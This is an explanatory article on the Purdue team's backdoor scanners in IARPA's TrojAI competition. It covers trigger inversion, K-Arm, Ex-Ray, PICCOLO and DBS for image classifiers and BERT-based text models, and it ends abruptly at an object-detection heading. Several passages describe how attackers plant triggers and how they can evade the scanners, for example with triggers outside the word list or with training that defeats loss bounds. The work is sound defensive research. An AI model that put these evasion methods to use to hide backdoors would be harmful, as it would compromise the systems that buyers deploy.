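# Guanhong Tao and the Purdue team in IARPA's TrojAI backdoor detection competition

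## How the competition worked and who competed for Purdue

TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. Between 2020 and 2024, the program held a series of contests in which teams wrote software to decide whether a trained neural network contains a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trained into the network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Xiangyu Zhang's group at Purdue University fielded one of the strongest teams. Guanhong Tao worked in that group as a graduate student and co-wrote most of the papers its detectors were based on.

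### The threat

Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) use traffic signs to explain the problem in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*. A classifier learns from examples to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. An attacker with access to the training pipeline adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labeled "speed limit sign". The trained network still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes the buyer's tests, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The yellow square is the trigger, stop signs are the victim class and speed limit signs are the target class. Researchers use "trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably.

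The trigger must be rare, because a common one would activate the backdoor by accident and reveal the attack. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives a military example, in which a network that classifies people as soldiers or civilians labels anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or none of the training data. TrojAI was meant for such buyers, who cannot search that data for stop signs with yellow squares. Competitors therefore had to work from the network and, in the early rounds, a few clean pictures for each class.

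IARPA presented the program to possible contractors in February 2019, published its call for proposals that May and started work in 2020. A second phase, from 2022, added new kinds of models and the task of removing backdoors as well as detecting them.

### A round, step by step

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, ran the contests. For each round, the test team trained networks on one task, planted backdoors in about half of them and split them into training, test and holdout sets. NIST published the training set with the answers and withheld the other two. The test set determined the leaderboard scores. In round 1 (June 2020), the training, test and holdout sets held 1,000, 100 and 100 models respectively.

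Each team developed its scanner on the public models. It then packed the scanner and its libraries into a container, a single file that runs the same way on any machine, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each container to a virtual machine with one graphics processor, disconnected the machine from the network and ran the scanner on the withheld models. For each model, the scanner had to return the probability of a backdoor as a number between 0 and 1. The scores appeared on a public leaderboard, but only the team received the detailed logs. A team could submit again about every 12 hours. Groups without an IARPA contract could also enter.

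NIST did not send out the test models. Reese and colleagues explain that researchers who had the models might have solved some cases by inspecting them manually, and the program was meant to produce tools that work unattended. Withholding the models took a good deal of extra software engineering, because research code usually runs with its author watching.

A team that submits twice a day and keeps whichever settings raise its score gradually fits its scanner to the test set, even though it never sees the test models. Running the same container on the holdout set, which consists of new models, exposes this overfitting.

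The test team built 19,264 models for the program's rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks of a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. The organisers shrank the public training sets from 1,000 or more models in each of the first four rounds to 12 in the first language model round (April 2024), because they wanted scanners that could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples.

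Scanners also had a time limit. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the Purdue group's paper on its K-Arm image scanner, gives the limits for the first four rounds. Dividing each limit by the number of test models gives the average time a scanner could spend on each model.

| Round | Test models | Time limit | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
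| 1 (June 2020) | 100 | 24 hours | 14.4 minutes |
| 2 (August 2020) | 144 | 24 hours | 10 minutes |
| 3 (December 2020) | 288 | 48 hours | 10 minutes |
| 4 (February 2021) | 288 | 48 hours | 10 minutes |

The months come from the dataset names. The round 3 leaderboard opened on 29 October 2020. *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020), published that day, gives the time limit as 36 hours, which would leave only 7.5 minutes per model. NIST may have extended the limit afterwards.

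### How NIST scored the scanners

In the early rounds, the score that counted was cross-entropy. A scanner's penalty for each model is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Its score is the average penalty over all models, so lower is better. A scanner that always returns 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.693.

The penalty grows steeply for confident mistakes. A scanner that is right on 90% of models and always returns 0.9 for "backdoored" and 0.1 for "clean" receives a penalty of 0.105 for each correct answer and 2.303 for each wrong one, so it scores 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33. If it makes the same decisions but returns 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty falls to about 0.01 for each correct answer but rises to 4.605 for each wrong one, and the score worsens to about 0.47. At 0.999 and 0.001 it scores 0.69, about the same as a program that returns 0.5 for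 everything.

Teams soon learned to clip their outputs, for instance by replacing anything above 0.9 with 0.9. Clipping limits how much a scanner's wrong answers hurt its score, but it doesn't help the scanner find more backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent significant time on such adjustments.

NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the success criterion as a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the score for returning 0.5 every time. Shen and colleagues put the target at 0.348. A scanner that returns only two probabilities must be right about 89% of the time to meet the criterion, even if it uses the best probabilities for its accuracy. The 90% scanner above meets it with 0.9 and 0.1 but misses it badly with 0.99 and 0.01.

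The same notice reports the holdout check, in which NIST reran the containers that had met the threshold on the test set. Of the five containers it lists, three stayed below the threshold on the holdout models and two rose above it, to 0.40 and 0.41. Purdue's entry, under the name "Perspecta", scored 0.281, and the best container scored 0.225. Each score was based on only 100 models, so that gap means little. The 95% confidence interval around Perspecta's score extended about 0.12 either way, which includes both the best score and the threshold.

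The program later made ROC-AUC its main metric. This is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Only the order of the outputs affects it, so clipping gains nothing, and both versions of the 90% scanner get 0.9 if its mistakes fall equally on clean and backdoored models. The change was intended to remove calibration from the contest, and it did. However, a buyer judging a single model needs to know what output is high enough to reject it, and a good ROC-AUC does not establish that threshold.

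NIST's leaderboard documentation, *Results*, warns that scores on either metric hold only for the dataset in question and do not indicate the general quality of a detection algorithm.

### Basic trigger inversion

The Purdue group's scanners build on trigger inversion. The scanner tries to construct a working trigger and rates the network by how easily it succeeds, rather than looking for signs of tampering in the network's parameters. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presented the standard early version.

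They reason that to make a clean network read every sign as a speed limit sign, one has to change a lot of each picture, whereas a small yellow square is enough in a backdoored network. A label is therefore suspect if an unusually small change can produce it.

The method describes a possible trigger with two arrays. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and this number sets how far the pattern covers the original picture there. Stamping the trigger on a picture *x* gives

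x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a suspected target label *t*, the scanner then adjusts *m* and Δ by gradient descent to minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here *f* is the network under examination. The first term is small when the network assigns the stamped pictures to *t*. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises large triggers. Without it the search could simply paint a complete speed limit sign over every picture. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ as the search proceeds, so that the trigger ends up as small as possible while still flipping more than 99% of the pictures.

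The scanner repeats this for every label to get one candidate trigger for each, then runs an outlier test on their sizes. Suppose a network has five labels and the candidates have sizes 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90. The distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. Wang and colleagues multiply this by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, and divide each distance by the result to get an anomaly index. The smallest candidate's index is 70 / 14.8, or 4.7. The scanner counts a candidate as a backdoor if it is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so it would flag this network.

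In their own experiments, the test gave all six backdoored networks an index above 3 and all their clean counterparts an index below 2. The triggers the search found were not always the ones the attackers had planted. For one face-recognition network, the planted trigger was a square of size 3,481, but the search found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the picture. This is good enough for detection, which only requires that some small trigger exists.

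Six pairs of networks with backdoors that suited the method made an easy test, and TrojAI broke the method's assumptions in several ways. One problem was computing time. Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per label on a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in all, and that was for a backdoor that works on pictures of every class. Many TrojAI backdoors affected a single victim class, as the yellow square affects only stop signs. To find one, the scanner has to try every pair of victim and target, which for 23 classes means 506 searches instead of 23. The contest allowed ten minutes, and Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not finish a 23-class network from round 2 in 15 hours.

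Some TrojAI triggers were colour filters over the whole picture, which a search for the smallest patch is not designed to find. Even in a clean network, a few pixels may be enough to change the classification from one sign to a similar-looking one, and the search then reports a small trigger that nobody planted. Such natural triggers became a main source of false alarms. The Purdue group built its K-Arm scanner to address both the false alarms and the amount of computation the search required.

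### The team and Tao's part in it

Four organisations held the main contracts: the chip company ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, SRI International and the government contractor Peraton, which was called Perspecta when the program began. Zhang's group worked under Peraton, so its entries did not appear under the name of Purdue. From round 2 onwards the team competed as "Perspecta-PurdueRutgers". Its code notes identify its round 1 entry as a "Perspecta" submission of 25 July 2020, and the time stamp and scores match those in NIST's notice. Not every leaderboard name that begins with "Perspecta" is Purdue's, because a group at Indiana University worked under the same contractor and competed as "Perspecta-IUB".

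"Rutgers" referred to Shiqing Ma, who was at Rutgers University during the image rounds and later moved to the University of Massachusetts. Guangyu Shen and Yingqi Liu, both at Purdue, share lead authorship of the K-Arm paper. Shen reports 14 first places in 20 TrojAI rounds on a personal page, *Guangyu (Noah) Shen*.

Tao joined Purdue's computer science department in autumn 2017, according to Purdue University's *Guanhong Tao* page, and was publishing with Zhang and Ma by 2018, before TrojAI existed. The final report's bibliography is the best evidence of what Tao did in the program. Tao's name is on 21 of its 127 entries, and the true number may be higher because the bibliography cuts many long author lists after three names. Tao is third author of the papers on K-Arm, the text scanner PICCOLO and the object-detection scanner ODSCAN, behind Shen, Liu or Siyuan Cheng. The author order suggests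 that others led this work, though it doesn't show who wrote which part of a scanner.

Tao is first author of four of the 21 papers, none of which is about a scanner. *Model Orthogonalization* (2022) is about hardening networks by increasing the distance between their classes. The others cover an adversarial patch attack (2023), the risks of customised chatbots (2023) and a backdoor attack on self-supervised learning (2024). Tao and Zhenting Wang share first authorship of the last paper, according to Purdue University's *Publications* page.

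The final report lists Zhang, Shen and Cheng as authors from Purdue and Ma as an author from Massachusetts, but does not list Tao. This omission doesn't mean much, because Liu, who shared the lead on K-Arm, is also missing, and Tao had left Purdue by then. Tao is now an assistant professor at the University of Utah. In a statement on the *Guanhong Tao* page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, Tao argues that AI systems need the same validation and verification as conventional software to prevent malicious manipulation, but does not mention TrojAI. Tao's views on the contest and on backdoor detection are on record only in the papers, nearly all of them written with Zhang and other members of the group.

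## The image-classification rounds, 2020 to 2021

The networks in rounds 1 to 4 classified artificial traffic signs that the organisers had pasted onto street photographs. In round 1 (June 2020) each network had five classes. From round 2 (August 2020) the networks had more classes, 14 in one case and 23 in another, and many triggers became label-specific, meaning that they affected a single victim class. A universal trigger makes the network classify a picture of any class as the target class.

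To make a network learn this restriction, the organisers also put the trigger on pictures of other classes and left those labels correct. Reese and colleagues describe some triggers that worked only in one place, such as the bottom left of the sign, and others that worked only in one colour, so that a red polygon activated the backdoor but a polygon of another colour did not. Other triggers were Instagram colour filters. A single network could hold up to four backdoors.

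Searching for selective triggers takes a lot of computing time. A network with 20 classes has 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of victim and target, plus 20 possible targets for a universal trigger. With ten minutes per model, a scanner that tries all 400 has 1.5 seconds for each, about a tenth of the time Neural Cleanse took per label on its face-recognition network.

Filters cause a different difficulty, because a search designed for one kind of trigger tends to miss the others. Cheng, Tao and colleagues tested this in *BEAGLE* (2023) on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, where guessing gives 50%. Neural Cleanse classified 88% of models correctly when the trigger was a universal patch, but 53% when it was a label-specific patch, and 55% and 45% for two Instagram filters. The Purdue group's earlier scanner, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation, 2019), had a special setting for filters. It reached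 90% on a simple filter that shifts one colour channel, but only 60% on a more complicated one and 58% on label-specific patches.

The usual remedy was to search separately for each kind of trigger and report a backdoor if any search succeeded. This only works if the kinds of trigger are known. Cheng and colleagues note that TrojAI's organisers published the types of trigger, their range of sizes and their possible positions before each round.

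### K-Arm

Scanners before K-Arm saved time by dropping most candidates early. A fast version of Neural Cleanse optimises a trigger for every label for ten steps, then continues only with the labels that have the smallest triggers. On one round 2 model with 14 classes, Shen and colleagues kept the best five labels after ten steps and dropped the true target label. ABS screens neurons instead of labels. It raises the activation of one neuron at a time, checks whether the network's predictions all move to one label, and builds triggers from the neurons that score highest. On one round 1 model, the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th, but ABS followed up only the top ten.

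K-Arm postpones the choice by borrowing from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts must divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and those barely tried. In K-Arm, each possible target label is an arm, and so is each victim-target pair. Playing an arm means running a short optimisation to find a trigger that is smaller than the last one but still flips the classification of more than 99% of the clean pictures. If ten passes over the pictures produce no such trigger, the attempt fails.

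The scanner first plays every arm twice. After that, it plays one arm at a time and chooses it by a score:

score = (first size − current size) / time spent + β / current size

The first term is the rate at which the trigger has shrunk, and the second is larger for smaller triggers. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its explanation makes clear that shrinking should raise the score.) Shen and colleagues set β to 100,000, so the second term is 50 for a trigger of size 2,000 and 333 for one of size 300. The rate of shrinkage matters most early on, when all the triggers are large, and size matters more later, once the optimisation has slowed for all of them.

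In 30% of turns, the scanner picks an arm at random regardless of score, so an arm that scored poorly at first can still improve. The search ends when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time. The scanner then reports a backdoor if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size, which was 300 for all TrojAI models.

Reese and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two contest models, numbers 15 and 18. In model 15 the true target has the smallest trigger after the first round of optimisation, so the fast version of Neural Cleanse would have kept it too. In model 18 the true target's trigger is still very large at that point and stays larger than many of the others until the fifth round, but it keeps shrinking and ends up the smallest. Cases like model 18 were not rare. In samples of 100 backdoored models from each competition round, Shen and colleagues found that the true target had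 the smallest trigger in only 60 to 70% of models after the initial optimisation, but in about 90% by the end.

Two additions made K-Arm fast and accurate enough for the contest. One is a screening step before the search. An attacker who plants the yellow-square backdoor also creates a weak link in the network between stop signs in general and the label "speed limit sign", so the target label tends to be high in the network's ranking of labels even for ordinary pictures of the victim class. K-Arm keeps a pair only if the target is in the top quarter of labels for at least 90% of the victim's clean pictures. An attacker who knows this can train the link away, but in a test on ten networks, the version of this attack that cut K-Arm's detection accuracy to 40% also lowered the networks' own accuracy from 80% to 65.5%.

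The other addition deals with natural triggers. Natural triggers between two similar signs exist in both directions, whereas a planted backdoor usually works in only one. K-Arm therefore optimises triggers in both directions for promising pairs and divides one direction's score by the other's. In a clean round 4 model, it found a small trigger from class 4 to class 20 that resembled the symbol in the middle of sign 20, and a trigger of similar size from class 20 to class 4.

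Shen and colleagues compared the scanners on 3,231 models from the public training sets. The table gives accuracy and average time per model.

| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 624 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| ABS | 67%, 543 s | 62%, 1,527 s | 71%, 1,435 s | 79%, 525 s |
| K-Arm alone | 90%, 276 s | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
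| K-Arm with screening | – | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |
| K-Arm with screening and two-way check | – | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

The bandit on its own was slower than ABS from round 2 onwards. Screening cut the time by a factor of ten or more, and the two-way check added 9 to 14 percentage points of accuracy while taking at most two or three extra minutes. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm took 62 to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS. That roughly fits rounds 2 to 4, but in round 1 K-Arm only halved the time.

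The accuracy figures favor scanners that call most models clean, because most of the models tested were clean. Shen and colleagues had left out the models with filter triggers, which some of the rival scanners could not handle. ABS had 79% accuracy in round 4 but a ROC-AUC of just 0.55, close to chance. K-Arm with both additions had a ROC-AUC of 0.89.

### Ex-Ray and the false alarms of round 2

Natural triggers caused the most trouble in round 2. The organisers had not yet reduced their number by giving the models adversarial training (extra training on pictures altered to fool the network). Most teams scored below 0.80 ROC-AUC in that round, according to Liu, Shen and colleagues in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*. The paper, with Tao as third author, presents Ex-Ray, an add-on that checks whether somebody planted a trigger found by another scanner.

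K-Arm's two-way check compares the sizes of triggers, while Ex-Ray examines their features. A trigger is natural if it works by adding the features that normally distinguish a speed limit sign from a stop sign, and probably a backdoor if it works through other features, such as a yellow square.

Pixels are a poor basis for this comparison because inverted triggers look like noise in both clean and backdoored networks. Ex-Ray instead uses an inner layer of the network, where each feature map responds to some pattern in the picture. It looks for the smallest set of feature maps that, when swapped between pictures of the victim class and the target class, also swaps the network's classifications. Liu and colleagues explain the idea with two people who differ only in their noses. Swapping their noses swaps their identities. Swapping both noses and mouths does too, but the mouths are unnecessary,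 so they don't count as a difference.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger in a clean network may succeed by hiding the features of a stop sign, without adding any that are typical of a speed limit sign. A search that only copied features from the target to the victim would miss the hidden features, and the trigger would wrongly appear to be planted.

Ex-Ray performs the search twice. The first search compares victim with target to find the natural differences. The second compares victim pictures with and without the trigger to find the features the trigger uses. Suppose the layer has five feature maps and the natural differences lie in maps 3 and 5. A trigger that uses only map 3 is natural, whereas one that uses maps 1 and 2 shares none of the natural differences and points to a backdoor. In practice, a map can have any weight between 0 and 1, and the scanner calls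 the trigger natural if the overlap exceeds a set fraction of the smaller of the two sets. Since both searches are imprecise, the scanner also tests whether each set works in place of the other in the swap.

On the training models of rounds 2 to 4, Ex-Ray removed 78 to 100% of ABS's false alarms. It increased missed backdoors by up to 30%, but overall accuracy rose by 17 to 41%. Ex-Ray also improved the accuracy of other teams' methods, by 25% for Neural Cleanse and 2 to 15% for a scanner by SRI International. It added 95 seconds per model to the 337 that ABS needed, which kept the total under ten minutes.

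On the withheld test models of round 4, Liu and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.549 for ABS alone and 0.902 with Ex-Ray. In round 2, the figures were 0.736 and 0.892. Shen and colleagues, however, report only 0.53 for ABS in round 2. ABS was evidently run with different settings in the two papers, so the size of the gain depends on which ABS score is used as the baseline, although the scores with Ex-Ray do not.

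An attacker could try to evade Ex-Ray by building the trigger out of the target class's own features. Liu and colleagues planted pieces of dog pictures as triggers for the class "dog". Ex-Ray caught every backdoor with the two smaller pieces, but only half of those with the largest. The largest piece made even clean networks classify 70% of pictures as "dog", so planting it gained the attacker little. A "clean" verdict from Ex-Ray means that nobody planted the trigger, but an attacker who finds a natural trigger can still use it.

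### Tao's paper on the search itself

K-Arm selects which trigger to look for next, and Ex-Ray checks the trigger afterwards. The optimisation between these steps was still essentially Neural Cleanse's, with its pattern and mask. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) replaced that optimisation.

The mask's total is only an indirect measure of a trigger's size. A mask with 100 pixels at full strength has the same total as one with 1,000 pixels at a tenth of full strength. The new method minimises the changes to individual pixels directly, without using a mask.

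The paper compares the resulting triggers by the number of pixels they change, their attack success rate and their robustness. It reports improvements on all three, with less computation. The comparison includes universal adversarial perturbations, an older technique for finding one faint pattern to add to every picture. On pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, such a pattern changed almost all of the roughly 50,000 pixels but succeeded on only 2% of pictures.

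Tao and colleagues present the method as useful to both attackers and defenders, since both benefit from a smaller, more reliable trigger. It came out after rounds 1 to 4 had ended and isn't in the final report's bibliography, so it probably didn't contribute to the scores below.

### The scores

The final report lists the results of the teams that used trigger inversion. A cross-entropy below 0.3465 met the target.

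| Round | Purdue ROC-AUC | Purdue cross-entropy | SRI ROC-AUC | SRI cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 0.91 | 0.30 | – | – |
| 2 (August 2020) | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 3 (December 2020) | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 4 (February 2021) | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.34 |

Purdue's ROC-AUC barely changed as the task grew harder, and its cross-entropy stayed just within the target. In round 4, Purdue finished ahead of SRI because the leaderboard went by cross-entropy at the time, and Purdue's probabilities fitted the answers better than SRI's. SRI ranked the models better and would have won under ROC-AUC, the program's later metric. Neither lead is secure because there were only 288 models, which gives a ROC-AUC near 0.90 a standard error of about 0.02.

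In round 2, the Indiana University group had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times the penalty for answering 0.5 every time. It must have given many wrong answers with very high confidence.

Purdue's results came from more than one scanner. Shen and colleagues report that K-Arm placed first in rounds 1 and 3 and second in rounds 2 and 4. Its score of 0.35 in round 2 narrowly missed the target. Liu and colleagues report that ABS with Ex-Ray placed first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3. The scores in the two papers are consistent enough to suggest that the two scanners took the top two places in rounds 2 to 4. ABS with Ex-Ray was the only entry to meet the target in every round.

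### Two checks by the evaluators

After the rounds, the program's test and evaluation team examined whether the scanners had learned to detect backdoors in general. It first ran each scanner from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two rounds and compared the scanners' cross-entropy.

The Purdue entries from round 2 did well on round 2 models, generalized slightly to round 3 and did poorly on round 4. Several round 3 entries also generalized to round 2, but none did well on round 4. Some round 4 entries did well on round 2 and passably on round 3, but SRI's did not generalize to either.

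Most of the increase in Purdue's range, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the program, came from handling models from earlier rounds. Those were easier because by round 4 the group had long had the public models of rounds 2 and 3 to work with. A buyer has to scan a model built after the scanner was finished, and Purdue's round 2 and round 3 entries failed on models only a few months newer than they were.

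For the second check, the evaluators looked for overfitting by running the round 4 entries on the training, test and holdout models and tracking the scores over time. Purdue's first entry did poorly on all three sets. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the withheld ones, so they had overfit to the public examples. The fifth entry did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it met the target. Later entries improved slightly, apart from one outlier that was probably caused by a bug. The last three were much worse, possibly because the team had started experimenting after meeting the round's target.

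The evaluators found no sizeable gap between test and holdout scores for the teams they examined, including Purdue. Purdue's round 4 score is therefore a fair measure of how well its scanner works on new models of the same kind.

### K-Arm as a baseline in 2025

Researchers still use the TrojAI models to compare scanners, and K-Arm is one of the standard baselines. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) presents TRODO, a scanner that measures how easily small changes to pictures unlike the training data make the network confident about them. It doesn't reconstruct triggers. In rounds 1 to 4, TRODO's accuracies are 85.7, 78.1, 77.2 and 82.8%, and K-Arm's are 90.0, 76.0, 79.0 and 82.0%. From round 2 onwards, TRODO takes about two minutes per model, while K-Arm takes 26 to 29.

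The K-Arm accuracies in the 2025 comparison are those of the plain version in the 2021 paper, without screening or the two-way check. The full version scored 89%, 91% and 89% in rounds 2, 3 and 4, well above TRODO, and took three to six minutes. The original tests left out filter triggers, so the two sets of figures may not cover the same models, but the 2025 comparison clearly understates what K-Arm could do in the contest.

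K-Arm does much worse outside the contest. Mirzaei and colleagues also built their own collection of models with eight published attacks, several of which spread the trigger over the whole picture. K-Arm averaged 65.0% when every triggered picture went to a single target class and 54.2% when each class had its own target. TRODO averaged 90.7% and 87.5%, respectively. Shen and colleagues had designed K-Arm for small triggers and explicitly excluded large ones and filters.

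## The text and object-detection rounds, 2021 to 2023

The contest moved from images to text with round 5 in March 2021. The networks in that round and round 6 (April 2021) classified text as positive or negative. Those in round 7 (May 2021) identified the names of people and places, and those in round 8 (September 2021) answered questions. A trigger could be a character, a word, a phrase or, in round 5, a whole sentence, and some triggers worked only in the second half of the text. Object detection followed in rounds 10 (August 2022) and 13 (February 2023).

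The Purdue group published two scanners for text, PICCOLO and DBS, and two for object detection, ODSCAN and Django. Shen and Liu share lead authorship of the text papers, and Shen and Cheng share lead authorship of the object-detection papers. Tao is third author on all four.

### Why the image methods fail on text

Trigger inversion works on pictures because a pixel can change slightly and still be a colour, and the gradient shows which changes help. Words have no such in-between values. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which many of the contest networks were built on, has about 30,000 tokens, each with 768 numbers. The gradient can be traced back to these numbers but not to the words themselves, because the table lookup is not a smooth function.

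A scanner can skip the table and search for the 768 numbers directly, but it then tends to find numbers that belong to no word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of model 231 from round 6, whose trigger is the word "immensity". The search found numbers that flipped the classification of all 20 test sentences, but the closest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

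GBDA, an existing method for fooling language models, instead gives every token a weight and feeds the network the weighted sum. When it searched for three consecutive tokens on the same model, it found "im", "van" and "duty", which form no word and flipped the model's output on 70% of the sentences. BERT splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", but GBDA treats the three positions as independent, so choosing "im" doesn't make it more likely to choose "men" and "sity".

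Trigger length is another obstacle. An image scanner can start with a large trigger and shrink it gradually, but a text scanner can't remove a word gradually. Starting with a long trigger doesn't help, because a long enough string of words will make even a clean network classify any review as negative.

### PICCOLO

PICCOLO searches over whole words. It represents each input word as a vector with one entry for each of 7,000 common words. An ordinary word has a 1 in its own entry and 0 in all the others. For an unknown trigger word, each entry holds the probability that the trigger is the corresponding word.

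The scanner then replaces the table lookup with two matrix multiplications:

e = x · M₁ · M₂

Here *x* is the word's vector, M₁ lists the tokens that make up each word, and M₂ holds the numbers for each token. For an ordinary word, the product equals what the lookup would have returned, so the converted network behaves like the original. For an unknown word, the product is a weighted average that changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient can reach them. Since each probability belongs to a whole word, the weights of "im", "men" and "sity" rise and fall together. On model 231, this was enough to recover "immensity".

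To search for a trigger, PICCOLO inserts two unknown words, each represented by a vector of word probabilities, into up to 20 clean sentences per class. It adjusts the probabilities until the network assigns the sentences to a suspected target label, and repeats this for every label. It then takes the ten most likely words from each vector (20 for networks based on GPT) and tests them alone and in pairs. If any word or pair flips more than 90% of the sentences to the target label, PICCOLO reports a backdoor.

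This test often misses long triggers. The trigger of model 22 in round 6 has seven words, including "discern", "commentator" and "belief". No single word or pair of them flips many sentences, but those three together do. The search ranked "commentator" only 330th, so the scanner would have to try every three-word combination of the top 330 words, about six million.

PICCOLO therefore has a further test, which checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to one of the likely words. BERT condenses a sentence into a summary of 768 numbers, and a small classifier turns the summary into a label. The test first trains a linear model to tell from the summary whether the sentence contains a given word, such as "belief". The weights θ of this model show which of the 768 numbers carry that information. Next, the test varies each number over its normal range and records how far the label's score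 moves, which gives the number's importance *I*. The sensitivity to the word is the sum of the products:

d = θ₁I₁ + θ₂I₂ + … + θ₇₆₈I₇₆₈

A large *d* means the network bases its decision on the same numbers that reveal the word. In model 22, "belief" scored 193. In a clean model, the most likely word scored at most 119. PICCOLO reports a backdoor when *d* exceeds 170. Liu and colleagues set this threshold by experiment, and it may not suit other kinds of network.

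PICCOLO correctly classified 90.7% of the round 6 test models. Its accuracy fell to 76.9% without the sensitivity test and to 81.9% with tokens in place of whole words.

The full evaluation covered 3,839 models, about half with backdoors. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, which trains a second network to generate triggers. Most of the models came from rounds 5 to 7, but 480 were made for two published attacks without a fixed trigger phrase. One of these attacks, Hidden Killer, rewrites a sentence so that it opens with a clause such as "when you". PICCOLO still classified at least 90% of the 480 models correctly. The rewriting makes certain phrases much more common in the poisoned training data, so the networks learn to react to those phrases, which PICCOLO can find.

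An attacker can exploit PICCOLO's 7,000-word list by choosing trigger words outside it. PICCOLO caught only 53 to 58% of models backdoored this way. A list of 21,000 words brought the rate back to 85% or more, but it was the longest that fit in the group's GPU memory.

### DBS and the temperature of the search

PICCOLO makes do with part of a trigger. The group's other text scanner, dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), tries to find a complete one. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, let the trigger be a weighted mixture of all 30,522 of BERT's tokens. Each token *i* has a score *w*ᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

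weight of token i = exp(wᵢ / λ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ / λ)

The number λ is the temperature, and lowering it during the search turns a mixture of tokens into something very close to a single token. With three tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.25 gives 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0.

Neither temperature works on its own. At a temperature of 1, the search easily finds mixtures that flip the classification, but it does so in clean networks too, because no network has learned to handle inputs that correspond to no token. At a low temperature, the search produces real tokens but gets stuck because almost all the weight is on one token. A small change in the scores has little effect until another token suddenly takes over, and the search settles on a token that does not work as a trigger.

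DBS starts at a high temperature and then lowers it. The planted trigger works at every temperature, so it remains a solution as the mixtures disappear. At regular intervals, the scanner checks the loss, which measures how far the sentences are from the target label. If the loss is below a set bound, DBS halves the temperature. Otherwise it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores.

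This kind of backtracking is possible because a planted trigger must have a very small loss, so a larger loss means the search has not found it. Most optimisation problems do not allow it, because there is no way to tell whether a better solution exists elsewhere. In a trial on 40 models per task, DBS raised many false alarms without the cooling and missed many backdoors without the backtracking.

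On the test models of rounds 6, 7 and 8, DBS had accuracies of 95.4%, 91.6% and 90.5%, while the best of four rival methods reached 85.4%, 89.7% and 78.3%. PICCOLO's results for rounds 6 and 7 work out at 91% and 90%, so DBS did at least as well with a simpler decision rule. DBS took three to ten minutes per model.

A complete trigger also helps repair the network. Shen and colleagues retrained 60 backdoored models to ignore the triggers DBS had found. This cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 6% and lowered accuracy on clean text by less than two percentage points.

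DBS depends on the planted trigger having a very small loss, and an attacker can train the model to avoid this. A moderate version of this attack lowered the scanner's accuracy to 80 to 85%, while the trigger still worked on about 80 to 85% of inputs. A stronger version lowered accuracy to near chance but also cut the attack success rate to about half. The published attack SOS, which trains the network to respond only to the complete trigger, poses a different problem. DBS classified 87.5% of SOS models correctly with a loss threshold of 1, but a threshold of 0.3 suited two other attacks, and a buyer who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know which to use.

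### Object detection and its thousands of boxes

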